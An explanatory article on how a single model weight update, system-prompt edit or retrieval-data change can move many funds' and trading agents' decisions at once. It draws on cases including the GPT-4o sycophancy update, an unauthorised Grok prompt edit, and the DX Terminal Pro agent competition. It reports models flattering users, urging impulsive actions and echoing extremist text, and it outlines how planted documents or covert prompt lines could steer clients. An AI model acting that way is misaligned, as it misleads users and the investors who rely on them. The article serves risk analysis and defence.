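# Steering Many Funds at Once Through a Single AI Model Update or Vendor Instruction

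## What do funds share when they use the same AI model, and who can change it?

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to answer questions, write documents and operate other software. Investment firms use these models to read company reports, compare stocks and sometimes buy and sell them. Few firms train one from scratch. Most pay a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to its model, or buy a product built on one. Funds with different owners, strategies and investors can therefore depend on the same model. A change to that model, the instructions it is given or the information it receives can then alter many investment decisions at once.

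A *shared model* is one AI model, or one product built on it, that many separate funds or investors use for decisions. How much two of its users have in common depends on which parts of a decision they get from outside and which they supply themselves.

### From a mandate to an order

A hypothetical fund invests in large European companies. Its mandate, the document that sets out the fund's goals and what it may own, limits any one company to 5% of the portfolio. A carmaker that makes up 4% has just reported poor sales. The portfolio manager asks the firm's research software whether the fund should keep the shares.

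The model receives much more than that question. A developer or vendor places standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, before every request, and clients often cannot see them. These instructions might tell the model to prefer cautious valuations, or to finish every answer with a score from one to ten. The software also fetches *retrieval data*, such as the carmaker's results, the morning's news and some price history, and adds it to the request. The model then computes an answer from all this text using its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Training changes the weights but answering ordinary questions does not, so thousands of clients can use the same weights in the same hour.

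If the model's answer is to halve the position, that answer must pass any checks the firm has installed before it becomes an order. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, a standards body run by market participants, describes the usual checks at trading firms: limits on an order's price, its size and the position that may result. These checks work independently of the AI. The *operating layer* is everything between the client's mandate and the executed order except the model, including the prompt templates, the displayed data and these checks.

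Shareholder voting works in much the same way. The software uses the fund's voting policy instead of the investment mandate, retrieves the company's meeting papers, and outputs a vote for or against. JPMorgan's asset managers use an in-house AI tool of this kind.

In the carmaker example, a person uses the model. A *trading agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it place orders without approval of each one. Many published designs divide the work among several agents, which *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) sorts into analysts, researchers, managers and traders. One model may fill all these roles, in which case a change to it affects every agent. Wang and Saxena add that builders copy a few of these designs, which share models and news feeds. The most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers publish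 code. However, stars work like bookmarks and don't measure how much money is managed with a design, and none of the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena examined included a way to execute an order.

### Developer, vendor and client

The *developer* trains the model and controls its weights. The *vendor* sells funds a product built on a model, and may be the developer itself. The *client* is the fund, adviser or investor whose decisions depend on the result. In a typical arrangement, where the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, their powers divide roughly like this:

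| | Can change | Can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, any standing instructions of its own, and which versions remain on offer | Requests and answers, unless a contract restricts this; seldom the final order |
| Vendor | The system prompt, the retrieval data, the default settings and the choice of model | What clients ask; if it is also their broker, their holdings and orders |
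| Client | Its mandate, its own instructions, its limits, and whether a person must approve | The answers and its own orders; seldom the full system prompt |

Robinhood, an American brokerage app with about 29 million customers, shows how the middle row can vary. In late May 2026 it began letting customers connect their own AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that allows an agent to use outside data and services. According to LexBlog, a connected agent can read the positions, balances and order history in all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in a separate account with money set aside for it. As a vendor, Robinhood supplies only data and a route to the market, while the customer picks the model and writes the instructions. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reported that the company disclaims any control, supervision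 or audit of these agents, although its support staff can look back at what a customer told an agent and what the agent did.

The product that Robinhood announced on 29 September gives the company a much larger role. Customers build an agent inside the app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a demonstration that offered three models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Robinhood chooses which models to offer, connects the data and presumably writes the system prompt. Customers can also subscribe to data and tools from eleven outside companies, including a tool that detects stocks going viral on social media (Robinhood, 2026). If two customers pick the same model and the same data feed, their agents differ in little besides the instructions and money they are given.

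It is less clear what the developer sees in this arrangement. Robinhood says it has signed zero-data-retention agreements with the AI companies, according to *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. These agreements protect customers' privacy and don't restrict model updates, but they would make it harder for a developer to check later what its model had been telling investors before and after an update.

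A client with enough money and staff can take over some of the developer's role, including deciding when the model's weights change. Bridgewater Associates, a very large hedge fund firm, worked with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab to *fine-tune* a model, which means training an existing model further on one's own examples and so altering its weights. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* reports that, in results published in June 2026, the fine-tuned model averaged 84.7% accuracy on six tasks of filtering financial documents, compared with 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT 5.5, the best off-the-shelf model in the comparison.

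Most firms are not in that position. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, and several national regulators surveyed financial firms in the third quarter of 2025. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports that 81% of the uses of generative AI (AI that produces text or other content, including language models) relied on commercial models. Almost half added retrieval, and only 15% involved fine-tuning. So firms commonly leave the weights to the developer and adjust what the model reads. Microsoft was the main outside AI provider for 47% of firms and OpenAI for 20%, but these figures are weaker evidence of shared weights than they seem, because Microsoft's cloud resells models from several developers.

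### Informing, recommending and acting

A model may *inform* an analyst, who reads its summary and then decides. It may *recommend* an action that a person approves or rejects. Or it may *act alone*, within limits that someone set beforehand. Having a person in between slows a change down and may stop it, but doesn't make the firm immune. If an update makes a model's summaries more pessimistic about companies with heavy debts, a hundred analysts at a hundred firms will read those summaries that week, and some of them will sell. Users of a shared model are pushed in the same general direction, but they don't all get identical orders, even without people in between, because clients ask different questions and a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

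By late 2026, the large funds that have named their model supplier mostly describe the lightest form of reliance. Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, and about half of its 700 employees write their own software tools with Anthropic's Claude model. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that staff use these tools to monitor the portfolio's 7,000 companies for risks and to prepare for meetings with them. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning, expects agents to eventually make some limited decisions while people watch, but he said in April that the fund was not doing this yet. The fund's chief executive named one partial exception, which is that AI analyzes when to trade and when to hold off, cutting transaction costs.

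Man Group, the largest listed hedge fund firm, has also chosen Claude. According to Hedgeweek, it manages $214 billion and will use the model across its public and private market strategies to digest data, analyse risk models and generate investment ideas. OpenAI is the supplier at Balyasny Asset Management, a firm with about 180 investment teams. *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026) reports that 95% of the firm's investment staff use the research system. That figure comes from OpenAI's showcase of a customer, and it counts anyone who uses the system, even lightly.

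These firms have less in common than their use of the same supplier might suggest. Norges Bank's staff write their own tools, and Man Group connects Claude to its own technology platform, so the two share a developer, and at times perhaps the same version of the weights, but not the operating layer. A Robinhood customer who selects Claude Opus 4.8 shares that developer too. An update by Anthropic could in principle reach all three, but a new system prompt at Robinhood would apply only there.

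The sum of $2.1 trillion and $214 billion is a poor measure of the assets Claude influences, because a firm can use a model without giving it control of any assets. A fund whose analysts summarise earnings calls with Claude, for example, has handed over none of its portfolio. Trading volume is a poor measure too. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, puts Man Group's at roughly $9 trillion a year, but that figure doesn't show how many of the trades began with an answer from a language model. Researchers who want to measure AI's influence have to sort firms by what the AI does. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* classifies more than 116,000 disclosures by American investment advisers from 2012 to 2024, in categories ranging from "AI-Autonomous", where AI directly drives investment decisions, to filings that mention AI only as a risk.

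The ESMA survey is the best recent count of what firms do with AI, and it points to modest use in investing itself. The 728 responses, 277 of them from investment managers, described 836 uses of AI, about half of them already in production. The most common were drafting, data processing, coding and translation. Portfolio risk management accounted for 20 uses, portfolio optimisation for 19, algorithmic trading for 10, high-frequency trading for 3 and automated advice for 2, together about 6% of the total. Agents made up 17% of all uses, and firms rated only a tenth of those agents, about 14 systems, as highly autonomous.

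Those proportions are probably higher at big asset managers. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer, and Portugal and Malta supplied 319 responses, compared with 10 from Germany and 5 from Luxembourg, where a large share of Europe's funds are based. The survey is also more than a year old and counted every use equally, whether it was a translation tool or a trading system.

Funds of the middle degree, where the model proposes and a person approves, have existed for a few years. Fortune (2024) described an exchange-traded fund called Intelligent Livermore, which used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together to assemble its portfolio, while people supplied the financial data and investment philosophies. Such funds stayed marginal. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) reports that the number of EU funds advertising their use of AI peaked in 2023, and that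 their returns did not differ significantly from those of other funds.

The hardest thing to establish is how many models act alone. Bank of England deputy governor Breeden said in *Agents of change* (30 June 2026) that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB review, so the two count as one piece of evidence. FMSB talked to its members, who trade in wholesale markets, and concluded that no trading system there runs with full autonomy and that generative AI does not, as far as its members know, place trades directly. The most common use was forecasting prices or volumes for a conventional trading program. Members have some reason to present their systems as well supervised. The economist Paul Kedrosky, who studies how AI models might synchronise markets, has no such stake, but he also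 told the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) panel in May that AI still had a relatively small presence among trading algorithms.

Automated trading is much older and more widespread than funds sharing an AI model, but the two are easy to confuse. The DESK's *ICMA 2026* (2026) reported that Aberdeen Investments adopted "no-touch" trading in 2023, mainly for index-tracking portfolios and small trades. Software executes the orders without a trader's help, and AI analyses the results afterwards. Bridgewater went further in 2024 with a fund of almost $2 billion that used machine learning as the main basis for its decisions. Fortune (2024) noted that the fund relied on technology the firm had spent more than a decade building, and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others would be added. A change at one of those developers would therefore have affected only part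 of the fund's technology.

Retail investors have moved faster than institutions, at least in number. The Information reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. The company had 27.7 million customers at the time. By late September more than 150,000 customers had an agent account, or about one in 190. A Robinhood executive told The Information in July that most were experimenting, some by setting rival agents against each other, and that some seemed to use the accounts mainly for research. Roberts wrote in September that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. But Robinhood said that agents use its tools that often, and checking a price counts as using a tool. That is about 200 uses a day for each customer with an agent account, which is plausible for lookups but hard to believe for trades.

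Those 150,000 customers had also brought their own agents, running on whatever models they liked, so they are not 150,000 clients of one shared model. The in-app product could lead more of them to use the same model, because Robinhood made one model, GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of 2026, while the others cost money with every request. Robinhood also set approval of each trade as the default, which would keep customers at the middle degree of reliance until they switch it off.

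## How does a change to weights, instructions or data reach every client?

The weights, the system prompt and most of the retrieval data are stored on computers that clients don't control. A developer or vendor can change any of them without sending clients anything, and every client's next request will use the changed version.

### New weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model that people already use. Engineers start with a base model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals might measure whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and their relative importance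 shapes how the finished model behaves. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and combines them into one update. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT without changing the model's name.

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked good on its own, and the combined update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released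 the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI didn't announce it, because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company edited the system prompt to soften the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

A sycophantic model probably wouldn't push all investors the same way, because its answers about a share would match what each manager already thought of it. An update that made a model's advice on indebted companies more cautious would push them all in the same direction.

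Clients that connect their own software to a model can avoid unexpected changes for a while through *version pinning*, which means staying on a fixed, dated version instead of receiving updates automatically. For example, a fund that requests "gpt-5-2025-08-07" gets the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, even if OpenAI has since released newer ones.

Pinning postpones a change but can't prevent it, because developers retire old versions. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 and that version of GPT-5, among other models, on 11 December 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for both. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though it may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. But it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, telling customers on 14 October 2026 that the model would shut down on 14 January 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days'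 notice in *Model deprecations*.

A fund can't avoid an OpenAI model's retirement by fine-tuning it, because OpenAI retires the fine-tuned version on the same date as the original. From 6 January 2027, customers of OpenAI's self-serve platform won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. If a fund's fine-tuned model is retired after that, the fund will have to go elsewhere to adapt a model to its own documents or return to the weights that everyone else uses.

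Microsoft's rules matter as much as the developers' own because Microsoft was the leading outside provider in ESMA's survey. It retires a generally available version 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. Customers on its standard service can move to each new default version within two weeks of Microsoft naming it, keep the old version until its retirement date and switch automatically then, or refuse automatic upgrades. If they refuse, their software stops getting answers on the retirement date. Customers who pay for reserved capacity have to do the migration themselves.

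On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two 2024 versions of GPT-4o and moved the standard deployments still using them to GPT-5.1, across seven regions in the United States and one in Sweden. GPT-5.1 had not been available on standard deployments before, so customers who wanted to test it in advance had to use another deployment type.

Retirement dates are public, so a fund that prepares can switch weeks before its competitors. This spreads out the effect, as does Microsoft's practice of upgrading region by region. Clients that turned on automatic upgrades and forgot about them are the most likely to change models on the same day.

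### Changes behind an unchanged name

A pinned model version can still change its answers. Even if the weights stay fixed, the answers also depend on the software and chips that run the model. A provider might also swap in a compressed copy to save money, without telling clients.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM APIs change. They monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses to which client software sends requests, at ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers used a statistical test to look for lasting shifts. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, including two changes across the four endpoints they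 tracked on Microsoft's Azure.

The method can detect a single step of further training, so many of those changes may have been too small to alter a stock recommendation. Of the 37 changes, 33 occurred at four companies (Chutes, Fireworks, Nebius and Lambda) that mainly host models whose weights anyone can download. But large funds that have named a supplier mostly named Anthropic or OpenAI.

Leading developers have also made unannounced changes, though by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude Sonnet 4's answers in 2025, including a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests. Clients saw no new version name. The bugs went undetected for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Still, an error that affects so few requests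 produces scattered bad answers and doesn't move every client at once.

Financial firms' own procedures can miss a change that a provider makes to a model. Banks keep an inventory of their models and check a model again when they change it. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points out that a model the firm validated yesterday may run on different weights today without any action by the firm, so nothing triggers a new check. The paper proposes suspending every affected agent as soon as the provider releases a new version, until the agent passes its tests again. If many firms adopted that rule, a single release would stop all their agents on the same day.

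### Edits to the system prompt

Changing a system prompt requires no training, and the new wording applies from the next request onwards. This is why OpenAI changed the prompt first on that Sunday night in April 2025.

Getting access to a model's instructions can be just as easy. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok on the social network X. According to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced, someone got around xAI's review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 and changed Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated things such as business software.

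xAI announced the next day that it would add checks on prompt changes, publish Grok's prompts and have a team monitor its answers around the clock. It did not name the person or explain exactly what the edit contained, so there is only its own word that the edit was unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

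Users noticed quickly because Grok replies in public and the inserted subject was out of place. An edit to an investment product would be harder to spot. If someone added a line to a vendor's prompt telling the model to be more cautious about carmakers, each client would privately receive slightly lower scores for those companies, with plausible reasons attached. Few clients would be able to compare their scores with another client's.

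Properly reviewed edits can also do damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026, mainly about Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to three changes in the software around the model. One of them, made on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When complaints arrived, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

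The other two changes were made outside the prompt. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. The product told users they could switch back, but most kept the default until Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. A vendor can therefore affect most of its clients by changing a default, even when they are free to change it back. The other change, on 26 March, had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which left the model without a record of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The company had struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback, partly because the three changes affected different users at different times.

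Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, noticed none of this. A fund that had built its own tools on the API would also have been unaffected.

Clients seldom see a system prompt because the vendor's server adds it to their question and returns only the answer. Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep the prompt private, since it is part of what they sell. Even when a prompt is published, its effects are hard to judge by reading it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still just predicting the next word. Anthropic's staff knew exactly what their line about word limits told the model to do, but they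 needed a wider set of tests to discover its effect.

### What the model reads

The Grok incident that Hall was discussing began on 7 July 2025, less than two months after xAI had promised tighter control. This time the fault was in code that prepared the model's input. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* dates the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time. According to NDTV, the update was active for 16 hours and exposed Grok to users' posts on X, including extremist ones, which Grok then echoed. Old instructions in the same code contributed. xAI stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, so the same weights produced very different answers when their input changed.

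In an investment product, the equivalent text comes from data feeds, filings, news and web pages. Suppose a data company records a European carmaker's debt as €90 billion instead of €9 billion. Every product that buys the feed will pass the wrong figure to its model whenever a client asks about that carmaker, and even a sound model will rate the company lower. Clients who ask about other companies will not see the error.

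A change in ranking spreads further because retrieval software typically searches a large collection and gives the model only the few documents that score as most relevant. If a vendor adjusts the scoring so that news articles outrank company filings, the model receives different evidence about every company, even though no document has changed. A single web page has the least reach because it matters only when the search selects it, but anyone can publish one, including people who want to mislead the model.

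Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, provide some evidence that the documents given to a model affect its recommendations. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index on how likely they were to beat the market. They repeated the exercise with the previous month's official filings attached, except on Gemini, whose free version didn't accept attachments at the start. The filings made the forecasts more accurate, but ten months and 35 companies are too few to measure the gain reliably. The developers also replaced model versions during the test, so an investor who used the same product throughout would have received advice from more than one version.

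One input can also spread through a whole firm. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system of 44 agents that builds a long-term portfolio from 18 asset classes. One agent reads economic data and web pages and labels the economy as expanding, late-cycle, in recession or recovering, and every asset-class agent reads that label. In a March 2026 run, the label was "late-cycle", with a risk of stagflation. The agent for US growth stocks considered this alongside the stocks' high prices, gave 60% of the weight to valuation methods and only 5% to a method based on past returns, and estimated a return of 6.2% a year. A standard blend of the methods would have given 8.2%. If a vendor sold such a label to many funds, one mistake in it could shift the same estimates at all of them. The labelling agent also saves its view to a file, so correcting the source would change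 nothing until the agent ran again.

### The routes compared

| | Weights | System prompt | Retrieval data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | The developer's training and release staff | Staff of the developer or vendor who can edit the product | The vendor, its data suppliers and anyone whose documents the software fetches |
| Speed | Training first, then a rollout of hours or days | The next request | The next time the software fetches the item |
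| Visibility to the client | A new version name and notice if the client has pinned a version; otherwise perhaps a release note | Low, unless the vendor publishes the prompt | Fairly high for a document that the product cites; low for the ranking |
| Precision of targeting | Usually low, because training affects answers on many subjects | Higher, since the text can name a company or type of request, but it may spill into other subjects | Highest: one company or even one figure |
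| Persistence | Until the developer releases or restores another version | Until someone edits the prompt again | Until someone corrects the source, and longer in saved summaries |
| Ease of reversal | About a day for GPT-4o, with the old weights at hand | Very easy | Easy for one feed, hard once copies have spread across the web |

In practice, the delay before anyone acted mattered more than the time it took to undo the change. OpenAI took its first countermeasure three days after the GPT-4o rollout began. Anthropic's instruction about word limits stayed in place for four days, the bug that deleted reasoning lasted 15 days, and the lower reasoning default lasted 34 days. A trading client would have placed orders by then, and restoring the old version would not cancel them.

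In some systems, the effects of a change could remain after it is reversed. The design by Ang and colleagues includes an agent that compares past forecasts with actual returns and rewrites the other agents' prompts and code, without human approval if the edit is small. If the agent had adapted those prompts to a faulty model, its edits would remain after the developer restored the old weights. However, the agent uses three years of results, so an incident of a few days would have little effect on its edits.

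### What stands between a change and the order

A client's own instructions can limit how much any one input counts. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk compared a simple prompt, which left the choice of criteria to the model, with a structured one that fixed six categories and their weights. News sentiment made up 80% of a category worth 15%, or 12% of the final score. On their scale from 0 to 1, a false story that raised news sentiment from the worst possible value to the best could add at most 0.12 through that measure, though it might also affect the model's view of the sector. The limit holds only if the arithmetic is correct, and the models made calculation errors, so a fund would do better to have ordinary code add up the scores.

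Their test portfolio bought the five highest-scoring stocks and bet against the five lowest. Under this rule, a small shift in a company's score leads to no trade if the company is in the middle of the list, but near the cut-off it replaces one company with another.

Some changes get no further than a fund's software because it can't use the model's new output. When Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts on several versions of Claude, some versions returned empty results and one wrapped its output in extra fields. A program that expects orders in a fixed format would reject such answers. The fund would then have no advice, perhaps on the same morning as other clients, but it wouldn't trade on bad advice.

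Funds with different mandates can respond differently to the same update. Suppose an update lowers the model's forecast for the European carmaker. A fund with 4% of its portfolio in the company may sell half of that stake. Another fund owns none and is not allowed to bet against shares, so it does nothing, and an index fund has to hold the company whatever the model's output. If the update had raised the forecast instead, a fund already at its 5% limit could not have bought more.

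A fund can also leave the size of each position to a *portfolio optimiser*, a program that calculates it with a fixed formula. A model update doesn't change the formula, but it can still change the positions if the formula uses the model's forecasts. A formula that gives every asset an equal share ignores forecasts, so it is unaffected if the updated model's forecasts are more pessimistic. Those forecasts do affect a formula that maximises expected return for a given risk, and the effect can be exaggerated because small errors in expected returns can produce large changes in position sizes.

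Ang and colleagues' system uses 21 methods to build a portfolio, five of which optimise directly on return forecasts. In the March 2026 run, those five received 19.5% of the weight in the final mix, so most of the portfolio depended less on the language model's predictions. But a language model also chose how to mix the methods. Ang and colleagues warn that if all the agents use the same underlying model, the 21 methods may amount to "a single hidden bet". They suggest running the agents on models from several developers and keeping the calculations in ordinary code.

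Mandate limits catch only large moves. That system had a hard ceiling of 6% on tracking error, which measures how far a portfolio's returns are likely to stray from its benchmark's. The recommended portfolio's tracking error was 2.41%, so a changed model could have pushed it much further from the benchmark before reaching the ceiling. Other limits were only targets. The system accepted the portfolio's expected volatility of 7.54%, which was below the intended range of 8% to 12%, with a note to the investment committee.

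A committee that meets once a quarter would have missed most of the incidents described above because they were over before its next meeting. When it does meet during an incident, its members still have to notice that something is wrong. People are good at catching some of the faults that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk corrected by hand, such as outdated figures and misread financial ratios. A change in judgment is harder to catch. For large US companies, the March run produced an expected return of 6.8% from methods whose separate estimates ranged from 4.0% to 12.5%. If an update had moved the figure to 6.2%, the memo to the committee would have included a reasonable explanation for it and no error for anyone to find.

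## What happens when many trading agents receive the same change?

DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds AI trading agents, ran a 21-day competition called DX Terminal Pro in February and March 2026. Each of 3,505 people put real money into an account, and a trading agent decided what the account bought and sold. All the agents used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the same prompt template. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the laboratory edited that template before launch, and how the agents behaved after the editing stopped.

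The agents traded twelve memecoins, cryptocurrencies that are usually based on a joke and have no business behind them. About every five minutes, the software sent the model rules and market figures common to all accounts, along with the individual account's holdings, settings and recent decisions. The model had to buy, sell or do nothing. Users could adjust five sliders, such as how often to trade and how much to spend at a time, and write a strategy in plain language, but they couldn't choose individual trades. The laboratory was therefore the vendor and its users were the clients, and one edit to the shared template could reach all of them within minutes.

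### Edits made before the launch

The laboratory revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. To compare versions, it replayed 3,000 saved situations with the same market data, holdings and settings. It also ran test populations, typically of about 2,000 agents, over many turns. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning by what seemed to have driven each decision.

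In version 2.8 of the prompt, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and agents mentioned fees in 3% of the reasoning samples. Version 2.9 moved the sentence to the first paragraph, and agents mentioned fees in 74%. Version 2.9 also added numerical minimums for how often an agent should do nothing, but it is hard to see why those would have made so many agents mention fees.

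An agent can mention fees without changing how it trades. Another test provides better evidence of an effect on trading. In that test, fees were the leading reason for 32.5% of the agents' decisions to do nothing. That share fell below 10% after the laboratory put the fee next to a reminder that these tokens typically moved by 10% to 50% a day.

Another edit changed how much money the agents invested. The competition regularly eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders with a share of the leading token, so an agent could do better by keeping a collapsing token than by selling it. The early prompt emphasized the crash, and when a token called DOGPANTS collapsed in testing, the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The laboratory rewrote the explanation so that it began with the payout. The share of capital invested in the affected test population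 then rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. The new text didn't tell agents to buy or hold, but it did explain the rule more fully, so the agents may have been responding to better information as well as to the new emphasis.

The agents treated the numerical minimums as targets, although the laboratory had meant them as gentle guidance, with a different figure for each setting of the trading-activity slider. By version 2.12, agents on the highest activity setting traded on 8.3% of their turns, while those on the middle setting traded on 10.7%. A client's own settings normally limit what a vendor's edit can do, but under this edit a client who asked for as much trading as possible would have got less than one who asked for a moderate amount. The slider worked again after the laboratory replaced the numbers with comparative wording.

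These tests are good evidence that small edits can change the average behaviour of many agents in the same direction. But the laboratory was testing its own product, and it used only one model in an unusual market with very high fees. A fund that pays a few hundredths of a percent to trade shares would have little reason to care where a prompt mentions the cost.

### What the agents did with real money

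The laboratory kept the model, the prompt template and the other software fixed for the whole competition. The live results therefore show how thousands of agents behave when they share a model, but not how an edit would affect them.

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts, or 45%, bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents couldn't message each other, but they all saw the same market figures, and every purchase raised the trading volume and recent price gain shown in the next agent's prompt. Barton and colleagues don't isolate a cause, though they think the shared model and prompt probably made the rush larger. People also chase rising memecoins, so some of the 1,544 accounts would probably have bought FEET anyway. Nobody knows how many, because the competition had no comparison group of human traders or of agents on another model.

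Most trades (92.9%) fell in five-minute windows in which some agents bought a token and others sold it. Barton and colleagues attribute this to differences between accounts. A cautious agent that already owned FEET and an adventurous one that didn't could read the same figures and make opposite trades, even though both ran on the same weights.

That percentage offers limited reassurance, because a window with 400 purchases and one sale counts as two-sided. The laboratory's count of 3,878 "sell cascades" may overstate the danger for a similar reason, since it includes every case in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. About 300,000 trades in twelve tokens over 21 days average roughly eight trades per token every ten minutes, so ten sales is not a very high threshold. The largest cascade was more striking, with 438 sales of one token at a median gap of 9.5 seconds.

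The laboratory's follow-up paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that the accounts' holdings also became more alike. The average overlap rose from 0.304 to 0.473, on a scale where 0 means that two accounts have no tokens in common and 1 means that they hold the same ones. Eliminating tokens would have raised this figure regardless, because the agents had fewer to choose from.

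### A list of nine assets

The follow-up also covers a newer system, in which roughly 100 agents at a time traded on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid between June and August 2026. Most used pretend money at live prices. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that follow an asset's price and let traders bet on a rise or a fall.

The software showed each agent a list of nine assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. The agents opened 46.5% of their positions in assets on this list, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. That gap is weak evidence by itself that the list influenced them, because an agent looking for fast-moving assets would be interested in many of the same ones without a list.

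The study compared gainers just above and just below the list's cut-off to separate the effect of the list from that of the assets. The list included the third-ranked asset but not the fourth, although their recent market behaviour was statistically indistinguishable. Appearing on the list multiplied selection by 1.75, with an uncertainty interval from 1.49 to 2.06. Barton and colleagues call this the one clean causal result in their record.

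A programmer could make such a change without touching the weights, the written instructions or any price. If the list grew from three gainers to four, the fourth would probably get more trades. Those trades could be bets on a rise or a fall, since about 78% of the agents' positions were bets on a rise and the rest were bets on a fall. The asset in fourth place would also keep changing, so a longer list wouldn't favour any one asset for long. Someone who wanted to favour a particular asset would have to choose which assets to display.

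Some edits had no useful effect. In the newer system, the laboratory told agents to calculate how far the price could move against them before the exchange closed the position at a loss. The agents wrote down the answer on 45.0% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their positions stayed the same size as before. The risk tolerance slider had a much larger effect. Each step raised leverage, the size of a bet relative to the money behind it, by about 0.4, for example from 5 times to 5.4 times. A vendor would probably have moved more money by changing the slider's default setting than by adding a paragraph of warnings.

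The agents' individual choices also often changed when the same situation was replayed. The laboratory replayed 280 saved situations three times each and didn't let the model stay out of the market. The two Qwen models in the test, which also ran most of the live agents, changed the asset or the direction of the bet in about 90% to 95% of the situations. Claude Fable 5 did so in 35%. An attacker couldn't count on a model this unstable to make a particular trade for a particular client. Over thousands of clients, though, random choices largely cancel out, so a small change in the odds of each choice would still affect their combined trades.

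### Does it help to use different models?

A fault in one model can affect everyone who uses it, so the obvious precaution is to use several. This works well if the models make unrelated mistakes, because one model's excessive buying then offsets another's excessive selling. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how closely related the mistakes are.

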